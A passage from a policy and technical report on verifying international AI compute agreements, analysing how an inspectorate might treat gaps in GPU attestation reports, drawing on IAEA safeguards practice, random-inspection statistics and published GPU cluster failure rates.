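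Congress has shown little opposition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November the Senate had included it in its own version of the defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for the final package on 3 December. Eastland reported that the bill had changed little in the negotiations, but Congress had not published the final text as of 4 December. If the bill passes on schedule, Commerce's final rule would be due around the end of 2027.

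### Honest operators who pay more

All three rules cost unreliable operators more than reliable ones. Suppose a fraction s of an operator's chips is silent at any moment because they have really failed, and the rest run at average utilisation u. If the inspectorate counts silent chips as fully used, it overstates the operator's computing by

s / [(1 − s) · u]

With u at 60%, an operator with a silent share of 1% is counted as having done 1.7% more computing than it did, and one with a silent share of 5% is counted as having done 8.8% more. Operators with old hardware or a weak power grid will tend to have the higher share ("Why failure rates differ between operators and countries" covers the size of these differences). They are also the least able to afford batteries and second network links, and their governments would have reason to stay out of an agreement that counted power cuts against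 them.

The usual reply is an allowance, under which the inspectorate would ignore silent hours up to the level normal for hardware of that age on that grid and charge only for the excess. This is fairer, but an evader could exploit it. An operator with an allowance of 5% that has only 1% of its chips silent for innocent reasons could keep another 4% silent without charge. It would also have a strong reason to exaggerate how unreliable its grid is.

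Commerce would have some freedom to make such distinctions under the Chip Security Act, since the June text lets it vary the mechanisms by region and company. But diversion risk is one of the grounds for doing so, so an operator in a country with both frequent power cuts and a smuggling problem could easily get the stricter treatment.

### When the charge becomes a price

A fixed charge has the opposite fault of being too easy on a determined evader. The large covert project in the last section needed 120,000 GPU-days, or 15,000 server-days. At $1,000 for each silent server-day above the allowance, hiding it would cost $15 million. A state prepared to spend billions on subverting verification would pay that.

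Charges that rise with repetition are harder to absorb. If the first server-day above the allowance cost $100, the second $200 and so on, the bill for n days would be

$100 × n(n + 1) / 2

An operator that exceeded its allowance by 10 days would owe $5,500, and the covert project would owe $11.25 billion. Charging by the server-day also stops an evader from saving money by claiming one long outage in place of thousands of short ones. A deduction from a computing quota would be tougher still, provided operators could not buy more quota, because an evader could not use money to escape the penalty.

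These charges depend only on how long servers stay silent. A flood that disabled 500 servers for 30 days would also come to 15,000 server-days, so an honest operator would get the same $11.25 billion bill. No operator would accept that without a right to prove that the flood happened, and the inspectorate would then have to send someone to check.

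## The case for treating a gap as a reason to check

An inspectorate that has to send someone to confirm a flood could also send someone to investigate other gaps before deciding who should be held responsible for them. Under this approach, if eight GPUs send no attestations for three days, the inspectorate looks for evidence that the operator doesn't control before it classes the gap as a fault or an offence.

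*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agreement would quickly collapse if the inspectorate treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs. The post recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. It also recommends that the two sides agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each step, until the inspectorate can tell whether technical error or malice caused the gap.

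Some faults clear when a technician restarts the server, leaving no broken part behind. Some inquiries will therefore end with nobody able to prove error or malice, and the agreement has to specify what happens in those cases.

### How nuclear inspectors handle a failed camera

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, then seal it and monitor it with cameras so they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. The agency calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge". A failed camera or a broken seal interrupts that continuity, much as a gap interrupts an attestation stream.

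The IAEA calls such an event an anomaly, which it defines as an unusual condition that diversion might cause or that makes it harder for the agency to conclude that no diversion took place. The second part lets inspectors open an inquiry without suspecting anyone. They examine the camera or seal, ask for an explanation and compare it with the facility's records. If they still can't account for the material, they measure it again, which is costly. To avoid remeasuring, the agency sometimes covers the same material with two independent devices, such as a camera and a seal, so that no single fault should disable both.

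If the answers remain inadequate, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement allows the agency to request a special inspection. The agency's Board of Governors can also find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, and report this to the UN Security Council. This finding has serious consequences, but it is not an accusation of diversion. An AI inspectorate would need to be able to make a similar finding about gaps that nobody can explain.

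In Iran, a claimed failure had a real cause but still left a question open. In June 2021 an attack damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj where the IAEA had four cameras. Iran removed the cameras and later showed the agency what was left of them, but the memory unit from one destroyed camera was missing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, publicly expressed doubts about its disappearance. Nobody disputed that the attack had happened, but the agency couldn't find out what the camera had recorded.

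Iran removed more of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022, and the agency later concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and could not restore it. Inspectors can reweigh stored uranium after a gap, but they can't observe what a workshop did during it. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem. After the three-day gap, an inspector could confirm that all eight GPUs were still in their rack, but not what they had been doing. To find that out, the inspectorate needs a record made during the gap by something outside the server.

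### Pings first, then a few visits

Inspectors are expensive, so an inspectorate needs a cheap way to decide where to send them. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied this problem for export controls at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, found that the two best ways to verify a chip's location are physical inspections and pings, which are timed replies like those described in the first section. An accompanying cost-benefit analysis found pings more cost-effective. CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably rely on pings, supplemented by a few physical inspections.

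There are so many chips that it would be hard to rely on visits alone. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At eight chips per server, that is over 56,000 servers, and inspectors who relied on visits would also have to check all the servers that weren't smuggled.

Pings work only on chips that respond, so an inspectorate following CSET's advice would be wise to spend a large share of its few visits on chips that have stopped responding.

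A remote video walkthrough, in which an auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera, is a possible step before on-site inspection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspection as effective but so labour-intensive that it should be reserved for high-risk exports. Video uses fewer resources but is easier to fake, either by staging the scene or by generating the footage with AI. The auditor can make faking harder by asking for unpredictable actions, such as turning over a particular board and holding a freshly chosen number beside it. That might be enough when one power supply has failed, but not when a whole building has sent no attestations for a month.

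Physical visits can also fail. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, local salespeople at NVIDIA and the server maker Super Micro often do the in-person checks on buyers of NVIDIA's high-end servers, even though they have an incentive to sell. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In the replica-server case described earlier, the smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. An inspectorate should employ its own inspectors, send them in pairs and rotate them between sites. The inspectors should test the machines instead of reading the labels.

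### How many claimed failures to check

The inspectorate doesn't have to visit every server that an operator says has failed. If a fraction f of claimed failures are false, and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability that they pick at least one false claim is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of claims are false, 29 random checks have a 95.3% chance (1 − 0.9^29) of finding at least one false claim. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of claims, so 29 would be enough for 1,000 claims or 100,000.

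Not every check will expose a false claim, since an operator may have a convincing broken part ready. If a check exposes a false claim with probability d, fd replaces f in the formula. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of exposing at least one false claim.

| Share of claims that are false | Every check exposes a false claim | Half of checks do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
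| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The bottom row is the earlier example, in which evasion causes 1 gap in 1,000. Random checks are a poor way to find evasion that rare. If the inspectorate sees 13,500 gaps a year and checks 1 in 100 of them, it makes 135 visits and has about a 13% chance of checking any of the 13 or 14 false claims.

But 13 or 14 gaps of three days each hide very little computing. The large covert project described earlier would need 5,000 such gaps. If the operator spread them over a year with 13,500 honest claims, 27% of all claims would be false, and ten perfect checks would probably find at least one. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a large programme than a single false claim, and large programmes are what an agreement on large-scale computing needs to catch. "How much computing could be hidden among claimed failures" calculates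 how much an evader could still hide.

An evader could try to avoid the checks by claiming one long outage in place of thousands of short ones. If inspectors were equally likely to check every claim, they would probably miss it. They should draw from a list with one entry for each day that each server was silent. A claim that 500 servers were down for 30 days would then get 15,000 entries, and the 13,500 honest gaps, at three days each, would get 40,500. The long outage would make up 27% of the list, and ten random draws would have about a 96% chance of including it.

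The inspectorate has to select the claims it will check unpredictably, and the operator has to explain the gaps before it learns which claims were selected. Otherwise, the operator could tell the truth about the gaps that inspectors would check and invent causes for the rest.

A suspicious result should lead to a closer look, not a penalty. If inspectors mistake 2% of real faults for false claims, an honest operator checked 29 times has a 44% chance of being wrongly judged at least once. Checking every gap would produce 270 wrong judgements a year.

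Random checks would also measure the share of gaps caused by evasion, for which both of the other approaches rely on a guess. Visiting only suspicious servers can't measure it, because they aren't a representative sample. An inspectorate that drew 299 claims at random and found them all genuine could say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of all claims were false, provided its checks were reliable. It could then use that figure to set its alarms.

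### Keeping the broken boards

Inspectors learn much more from checking a claimed failure if they can examine the part that failed. The agreement should therefore require operators to keep broken GPU boards and power supplies until the inspectorate has decided whether to check the claimed failure. A technician can then test a board and compare the damage with the operator's account.

Keeping the parts also stops an operator from using the same one as evidence of two failures. The inspector can mark or seal each board after examining it, and the inspectorate can record its serial number. An operator that wanted to claim 5,000 power-supply failures would then need 5,000 broken power supplies, and the manufacturer's sales records should show that the operator had bought replacements.

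Custody matters even more for boards that never return to service. Once an operator has declared a GPU permanently dead, the inspectorate stops expecting attestations from it. If the GPU actually works, the operator can move it to an undeclared building or sell it to a smuggler without creating another gap. Pings wouldn't expose this either, because nobody expects the chip to answer.

Nuclear inspectors handle a similar problem with uranium by balancing accounts. They take the stock at the last inventory, add what has arrived, subtract what has left and compare the result with what they find. Suppose an operator starts the year with 10,000 GPUs, receives 300 replacements and sends 280 broken boards back to the manufacturer. It should then have 10,020. If inspectors count 9,900 in the servers and 60 in the broken-parts store, 60 are missing. A small difference in a uranium account may be only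 measurement error, but GPUs can be counted exactly, so the operator should be able to say where each of the 60 went.

Repair and return records make this calculation possible. A board that goes back under warranty should appear in the records of the operator, the carrier and the manufacturer, so an operator that invented a return would need the other two companies to cooperate. If the operator and the manufacturer belong to the same state, that protection mostly disappears. An agreement between rivals would probably need a jointly guarded store, and witnesses whenever anyone destroyed a board.

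Identifying a dead board is difficult because it can't sign a challenge. The inspectorate would need photographs, taken at installation, of features on every board that are harder to remove than a label. There may be a better test for a chip that starts reporting again after a gap. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying GPUs by the characteristics of their hardware, because someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key and let another machine answer in its place. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. If it also works on large fleets, an inspectorate could confirm that the eight GPUs reporting on the fourth day were the same eight that went silent on the first.

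### Measuring from outside the server

A returned chip or a broken board is weak evidence of how a server was used over three days. The sealed rack meter from the last section provides better evidence. An eight-GPU server of the H100 generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so three days at full load would use about 720 kilowatt-hours. Meter readings would easily distinguish that from a dead server, but they would be less useful for distinguishing an idle server from one doing light work.

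A power meter for the whole building would be too coarse to show whether a single server has lost power. In a hall that draws 10 megawatts, one server accounts for about a thousandth of the load, so ordinary variation could easily hide its loss. The meter is more useful for checking a claim that many servers lost power, because if 500 had, the load should have dropped by several megawatts.

The inspectorate must also control the meter. An electricity company's records are good evidence against a private operator, but a state evading an international agreement could instruct the company to alter them. Even a sealed meter measures only the circuit it is on, so inspectors would have to check that no second cable powers the rack.

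NVIDIA's own power readings may become harder to forge. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, which relays a report by The Register, Fleet Intelligence signs its power, temperature and network-delay readings with the certificate built into each GPU. NVIDIA's documentation does not confirm this, but if it is right, an operator could not simply type in false temperatures. The signed readings would still come through the same software and network as the attestations, so they would often go missing at the same time.

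Network taps, which copy or record the traffic passing through a cable, provide a second kind of evidence. Servers in a large training run constantly exchange data, so a tap on the links between them would show whether a supposedly dead server was still taking part. It would not detect a server working alone on a small job, because its eight GPUs can exchange data without using those cables.

The traffic may contain trade secrets, so designs for verifying AI agreements are meant to avoid handing it over. The tap can store only a hash of each stretch of traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. If the inspectorate later asks about a particular stretch, the operator supplies it inside a secure facility, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed it.

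The same records allow the inspectorate to re-run samples of the work. The operator declares what its chips did, keeps the code and data, and saves the state of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose a short stretch of the work at random and repeat it on chips they trust. If the result matches, apart from small rounding differences, the chips probably did what the operator declared.

A server that was off did no work to re-run, but re-running the rest of the training job can still test the operator's story. If one server really failed, the run should have paused, slowed down, or moved that server's share to a spare. If the saved states show that training continued at full speed with no spare available, the claimed failure is probably false. But an operator that took the server out of the declared run and gave it secret work would leave records consistent with a fault. Only the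 power meter, or a tap that recorded the secret traffic, would contradict them.

Outsiders occasionally detect chips that operators didn't mean to reveal. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes how Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 restricted GPUs through an NVIDIA monitoring tool. Operators install the tool for their own use, but people outside the data centre can often reach it, sometimes without a password. If a server stopped sending attestations but still published its GPU temperatures online, a dead power supply would be a very unlikely explanation. An inspectorate could look for such cases with little effort, but it couldn't count on finding them, since an operator can close the connection. Lava also couldn't establish where the 32 GPUs physically were.

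### What published weights reveal about chips

An AI model can also contain traces of the hardware that produced it. On 12 November 2026, the researcher Will DePue published a method for inferring the type of GPU from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He calls the method checkpoint forensics.

Before training starts, software fills the weights with pseudorandom numbers, and the same starting value, or seed, always produces the same sequence. The GPU divides this job among its processing blocks, each of which runs 2,048 threads. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, NVIDIA's Hopper chips have 132 blocks, while its newer Blackwell chips have 148 in the B series and 152 in the GB series. That makes 270,336, 303,104 and 311,296 threads respectively. The number of threads affects which random number goes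 in which position, so the same seed gives a different layout on each type of chip. Some of this layout can survive training.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and hardware, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. Using a real Blackwell B300, he reproduced 445 complete rows of the initial weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, with every bit matching. An older H100 did not give the same result. He found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time.

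Those 24 successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that was wrong 1 time in 9 would still get 24 in a row right about 6% of the time. The match on 445 rows is much stronger evidence, because it seems very unlikely to be chance. Tom's Hardware adds that an AMD chip could conceivably be set up to imitate the 148 or 152 blocks, but that the researchers tested this for DeepSeek V4 and the AMD weights did not match.

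The method would help an inspectorate in some cases. For example, an operator that had declared only Hopper chips and then released a model with a Blackwell pattern would have to explain where it got the Blackwell chips. The explanation might be innocent, because the pattern does not show where the chips were, and Chinese companies can apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally.

DePue's method is better suited to finding undeclared chips than to explaining why declared ones stopped sending attestations. It identifies a type of chip rather than a particular one, so a model trained on declared Blackwell GPUs during a falsely reported power failure would look the same as one trained on them openly. It also depends on the training software and needs the weights, which a secret project has no reason to publish. The pattern it detects is set when software first fills in the weights, so an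 evader could presumably do that step on a permitted chip and train the model on others.

### Access, delay, cost and secrecy

Checking depends on access, which a state can refuse. North Korea rejected the IAEA's request for a special inspection in 1993 and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the operator. In March 2022 the IAEA lost the data feed from its monitoring equipment at Chornobyl, which Russian forces had seized, and its inspectors couldn't get there for weeks. An agreement should treat these cases differently. If an operator turns inspectors away, the inspectorate could count the missing hours as full use. If a war keeps them away, it should leave the gap open and count the chips when it can.

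Even with access, an inspector may arrive after a three-day gap has ended. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it, allows visits at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases when inspectors are already on the site. An AI agreement could copy these notice periods, or station inspectors near the largest data centres. A day's notice could give an operator time to swap a power supply, but not to stage 500 flooded servers. Sealed meters and stored boards make speed less important, because an inspector can still examine them weeks later.

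A slow check also matters less if the evader has to make many false claims. At 135 visits a year, the inspectorate makes one every 2.7 days, so the ten checks needed to find the year-long covert project would take about 27 days. If only half the checks exposed a false claim, it would need 21 checks, or about 57 days. Both are well below the six months that Gan's model suggests could be too long, but the inspectorate would still need time to follow up what it found.

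The cost depends mainly on how many gaps lead to a visit. If a visit costs $10,000, an illustrative figure, 135 visits cost $1.35 million a year and checking all 13,500 gaps this way costs $135 million. The meters, taps and parts stores are extra and may cost more than the visits, because the inspectorate has to install them everywhere before it knows which servers will stop sending attestations.

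Secrecy is harder to deal with. An inspector inside a data centre can see how many servers there are and how the operator has connected them, which a company or its government may not want a rival to know. The inspectorate can reduce exposure by starting with the evidence that reveals least. A power meter shows how much electricity a rack used and nothing about the model. A broken GPU board reveals little, since its main memory loses its contents without power, and the operator can keep the server's drives. A visit reveals more, and re-running work may require the operator to bring its code and weights into a secure facility, but most claimed failures should be resolved before that stage.

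Hoefer makes a related objection to tracking chips, arguing that a chip's location is informative only in context because chips sit inside servers that are often part of opaque, many-layered systems. An inspector who finds the example server in its rack with a new power supply learns that it wasn't smuggled. But if nobody had metered the rack beforehand, the inspector may be unable to tell whether a customer used the server for banned work during those three days.

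## How often GPU clusters fail, and which failures stop the reports

How well each of the three approaches works depends on how many gaps an honest operator would have. The figure used so far, 13,500 a year for 100,000 GPUs, comes from records of large training runs. AI companies count failures in these runs carefully because one broken GPU can stop a job that occupies thousands. But they count stopped jobs, and most of the GPUs in a stopped job can still send attestations.

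### What the training records show

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run by Meta on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions and attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones to hardware.

Meta's table of causes attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives their share as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the counts for all the causes add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%.

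To compare runs of different sizes, we can divide the number of failures by the number of server-days. A server-day is one server running for one day. With eight GPUs to a server, Meta had 2,048 servers, so the rate of hardware interruptions was

0.78 × 419 / (2,048 × 54) ≈ 0.0030

or about 3.0 per 1,000 server-days. An operator with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers, so at that rate it would have 37 hardware interruptions a day, or 13,500 a year.

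Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Hardware again caused 78% of them, but faulty GPU computation, previously the top cause, fell to 7.4% after Meta fixed specific faults and isolated misbehaving GPUs. The GPUs' main memory was now the top cause, with 155 of the 678 interruptions.

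The same paper also gives a much higher rate, at which a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. That works out to 6.4 failures per 1,000 server-days. At the 2.3 rate, the job would fail about every 50 minutes. The paper calls the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so the 2.3 rate is probably safer to use.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers newer chips, in a cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs. The company recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 server-days. With so few events, chance could explain much of the difference from the Llama 3 rate. If failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.9 to 7.9.

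The largest count comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 778,135 training jobs over three months. Its text gives 38,236 "explicit" failures, which come with an error message or similar sign, and 5,948 "implicit" ones, such as a job that hangs. The rows of its table, however, add up to 39,687 and 6,096. The paper doesn't report how many servers ran these jobs, so neither set of totals yields a failure rate. It does give enough detail to calculate a rate for two jobs that each used 9,600 GPUs.

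The table below adds four smaller or older cases. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) covers two early language models, BLOOM and OPT. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems "almost every week" on 480 GPUs, entered in the table as one a week. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs.

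| Job or cluster | What the source counted | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs | GPU failures | 3 to 6 |
| OPT, 992 GPUs | All interruptions | 23 or more |
| Meta, 1,024 GPUs | Job failures | 24 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions | 3.8 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Hardware interruptions | 3.0 |
| K2, 480 GPUs | Hardware problems | about 2.4 |
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs, three months | Failures that led it to remove servers | 1.3 |
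| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs, one month | Failures that led it to remove servers | 2.2 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | Failure events | 4.9 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 2.3 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Hardware interruptions | 1.8 |

Most of these rates are between 1 and 6. OPT's is much higher, partly because it includes infrastructure problems and other outside causes. The Meta figure for 1,024 GPUs has no breakdown. "Why failure rates differ between operators and countries" covers such differences.

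### An interrupted job is not a gap

When one GPU failed during the Llama 3 run, the other 16,383 had to stop training but still had power and working network connections. If Meta had been sending attestations to an inspectorate, the failure might have stopped the attestations from one chip, or from the eight in its server.

A training job can also recover long before the hardware does. Wan and colleagues kept spare servers ready, so when a GPU became unavailable, they could restart training an average of 10 seconds after locating the fault. The failed GPU may have been out of service for days.

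A server can also leave a job without stopping work. Lablup describes operators keeping slow servers out of the main training job by giving them small jobs of their own. One server spent all its excluded time running these small jobs, so its GPUs could have attested throughout, even though a record of the main job would show the server as missing.

Training records also miss some gaps. An expired token or a hung export program can stop a server's attestations while the server keeps training normally. Nobody running the job would notice, so the rates above don't include these gaps.

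We can roughly estimate how many failures immediately stop a chip from reporting by counting those in which a GPU or its server stops responding. ByteDance's table lists 76 cases of an unavailable GPU and 203 crashes of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which together make up 0.6% of failures. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, were far more common, at 19,968, and many other jobs failed because a server ran short of memory or disk space.

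The share is higher in other records. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, kernel faults and system reboots caused 77 of the 678 interruptions, or 11%. At Lablup, two GPUs dropping off the bus and two unreachable servers made up 4 of the 17 events, or 24%. ByteDance's share is probably lowest because its table covers every training job on the platform, including many that failed due to bugs in their own code.

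Many other failures cause a gap later, when the operator repairs the server. A GPU with failing memory may attest normally until a technician switches off the server and removes the board. The rate of hardware interruptions is therefore a better guide to the number of gaps than the share of failures that stop attestations immediately would suggest. These later gaps should be easier to verify, because the operator can announce the repair in advance and a final attestation can confirm which chips are in the server before it is switched off.

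### Which failures silence a chip

The table below shows how the main kinds of failure would probably affect the attestations of an eight-GPU server. These studies recorded errors and interruptions, not attestations, so the "Do reports stop?" column is inferred from how each fault affects the hardware. The lengths are also rough, because only a few of the studies timed anything comparable.

| Failure | Do reports stop? (inferred) | Chips silent | Likely length | Does the same chip return? |
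|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory error | Often not, until a reset or repair | 1, or 8 if the server restarts | Minutes for a reset, days for a new board | Yes, unless replaced |
| GPU drops off the bus | Yes | 1, then 8 during a reboot | Hours, or days for a new board | Usually |
| Driver or control processor crashes | Probably | 1 to 8 | Minutes to two days | Yes |
| Server crashes | Yes | 8 | Minutes, if a reboot works | Yes |
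| Server loses power | Yes | 8 | Hours to days | Yes |
| Link in the training network fails | No, if reports use another network | None | No gap | Never left |
| Link in the management network fails | Yes | 8, or about 250 behind one switch | Seconds to days | Yes |
| Cooling fault | Only if the server shuts down | 8 or more | Hours to days | Usually |
| Silent data corruption | Not until testing or repair | None at first, then up to 8 | Hours to days | Not if replaced |
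| Maintenance | Yes, during the restart | 8 per server | Minutes to hours | Yes |

**Memory errors.** A recent GPU can often survive a serious memory error by replacing the faulty row of memory with a spare one or shutting down only the program that was using it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation on Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois. It found that these methods kept the GPU working after 70.6% of double-bit errors, which the memory's error correction can't repair. The GPU still needs a reset before it can use the spare row, so a short gap in the reports may follow.

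Nobody was monitoring for one memory error on Delta, so nobody reset the GPU and the error lasted 17 days. It produced over a million duplicate log entries, which shows that the server was running throughout. An inspectorate might have seen one silent chip in a server whose other chips were reporting normally.

Lablup's monitoring recorded a GPU dropping off the bus on 20 October 2025. Signals from the server's hardware to its processor fell from about 300,000 every 30 seconds to between 70,000 and 100,000, and the number of running programs fell to zero. The server kept sending these readings, so a heartbeat would probably have continued too.

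Rebooting the server usually brings the GPU back. The same server failed again on 9 and 29 November, so it must have returned to service after each of the first two failures. Another server in the cluster stopped recognising one of its GPUs without logging any error code, and operators replaced the GPU on 17 November. An inspectorate would have seen the old GPU's attestations stop for good and the new GPU's begin.

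Such failures seem fairly rare. Delta logged 31 of them on 206 servers in 855 days, or about 0.18 per 1,000 server-days, although most of its servers had only four GPUs.

**Driver and control-processor crashes.** Newer NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor, the GSP, that takes over some of the driver's work. When it stops responding, the driver loses control of the GPU, and attestation probably fails because the request has to pass through the driver. Cui and colleagues counted 2,136 GSP errors on Delta, 99% of which either recurred or left the GPU unusable.

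After such an error, Delta's staff let jobs on the server's other GPUs finish, then reboot the whole server. In one case the process took 23 hours. The failed GPU would probably have sent no attestations during that time, while the others could have attested until the reboot. The wait, maintenance and reboot together can take up to 48 hours.

An error code also doesn't prove that the hardware was at fault. Wan and colleagues traced 62 errors from one month of ByteDance's largest jobs in which a program had tried to use memory it shouldn't. Users' code caused 41, and the infrastructure caused 21.

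**Server crashes and power loss.** Salpekar and colleagues found that kernel faults were usually temporary and that a reboot fixed them. The resulting gap in attestations should be much shorter than three days.

Failed power supplies, the explanation given in the opening example, caused only 3 of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would have about 120 such failures a year. Because this estimate rests on only three events, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 360. Even 360 is far fewer than the thousands of false claims a large covert project would need.

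A power failure can also affect a whole site. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, none of them caused by GPU errors. Networks caused three, file systems caused two, maintenance caused two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

**Link faults.** The effect of a link fault depends on which network it is in. Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for training, storage and management. If attestations travel over the management network, a broken training link could stop 500 GPUs without interrupting any reports. A broken management link would stop the reports from eight healthy GPUs while they continued training at full speed. This is the hardest accidental fault to tell from evasion, because the server really is doing unreported work.

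*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites an Alibaba figure that 0.057% of links between servers and their rack switches failed each month. If management links fail as often and each server has one, an operator with 12,500 servers would have about seven failures a month. A failed switch would stop reports from more servers at once. ByteDance's tests included a switch failure that removed 32 servers, or 256 GPUs if each server had eight.

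Brief link dropouts, known as flaps, are much more common than lasting link failures. Borrill cites an industry projection of one flap every 12 minutes in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Most reports delayed by a flap should get through on a retry.

Some faults slow a link without breaking it. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which slowdowns caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Such slowdowns can severely slow a training job, but the chips can still attest.

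Other link faults disappear after a restart. Across 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, restarting training was enough to fix 22.7% of failures. Wan and colleagues attribute these failures to temporary problems such as a dropped connection.

**Cooling faults.** A GPU that gets too hot usually slows down first, so its attestations should continue. Only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs came from system cooling. But a serious cooling fault could force an operator to shut down a whole hall, and hundreds of servers would stop reporting within minutes of each other.

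**Silent data corruption** occurs when a GPU produces wrong results without reporting an error. The GPU can still sign a valid attestation. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. An operator may take a suspect server out of use for testing. If the tests need unapproved software, the server's attestations could fail verification. The 37 interruptions would then produce at most a handful of gaps in the attestations.

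**Maintenance.** *TrainMover* points out that AI servers need frequent security patches and driver and firmware updates. The number of maintenance gaps depends heavily on how often chips have to report. Suppose 12,500 servers each go down for a 30-minute restart once a month, for a total of 150,000 restarts a year. If the chips attest every 24 hours, 1 restart in 48 will coincide with an attestation, causing about 3,100 gaps a year. If they attest every five minutes, all 150,000 restarts will cause gaps. An inspectorate that asked for more frequent reports could therefore see over ten times as many maintenance gaps as hardware gaps, even though the operator's equipment was no less reliable.

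### How many chips are silent at once

An inspectorate also needs to know how long honest gaps last. The silent share, or the fraction of chips silent at a given moment, is the failure rate multiplied by the average length of an outage. With Llama 3's rate of hardware interruptions and outages of three days, it is

0.00296 × 3 ≈ 0.9%

For 100,000 GPUs, that is about 111 servers, or about 890 GPUs, not reporting, assuming every hardware interruption stops all eight GPUs in a server from reporting. If each interruption stopped only the faulty GPU from reporting, about 0.1% of the GPUs would be missing.

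The three-day repair time is an assumption, and there is little evidence on how long repairs actually take. Lablup measured how long training stopped after a failure. The median was 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job and 1.9 hours when software did, and the longest stoppage lasted 53 hours. These times don't show how long the broken server was out of service, because the job could restart on a spare.

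Lablup's account also includes a delay caused by licensing. After staff replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so servers that should have been ready couldn't rejoin the cluster, and attempts to restart training failed for hours. The operators later switched to licences that weren't tied to particular machines. Offline licensing could cause the same problem on a larger scale if replacement chips arrived before their licences did.

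Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* considers how many spare servers a cluster of a million GPUs would need. It assumes that replacing a server takes one day, which it calls pessimistic, and calculates that 480 of 125,000 servers, or just under 0.4%, would be out of service at any moment. It expects the loss to stay below 1% even if replacements that need manual work take several days. Epoch AI assumed these replacement times rather than measuring them.

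The closest measurement of a silent share comes from Delta, where Cui and colleagues found that the average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, 500 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 would be unavailable at any given time. Llama 3's failure rate would produce the same share if outages lasted 1.7 days on average, so three days may be somewhat too long. But Delta's figure isn't quite a silent share, because a server finishing old jobs before a reboot counts as unavailable even though its chips can still attest.

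The next table shows how the silent share changes with the failure rate and the length of the outage. The lowest rate is based only on the two unreachable servers in Lablup's cluster. All the figures assume the whole server goes silent.

| Failures per 1,000 server-days | One-day outage | Three-day outage | Seven-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
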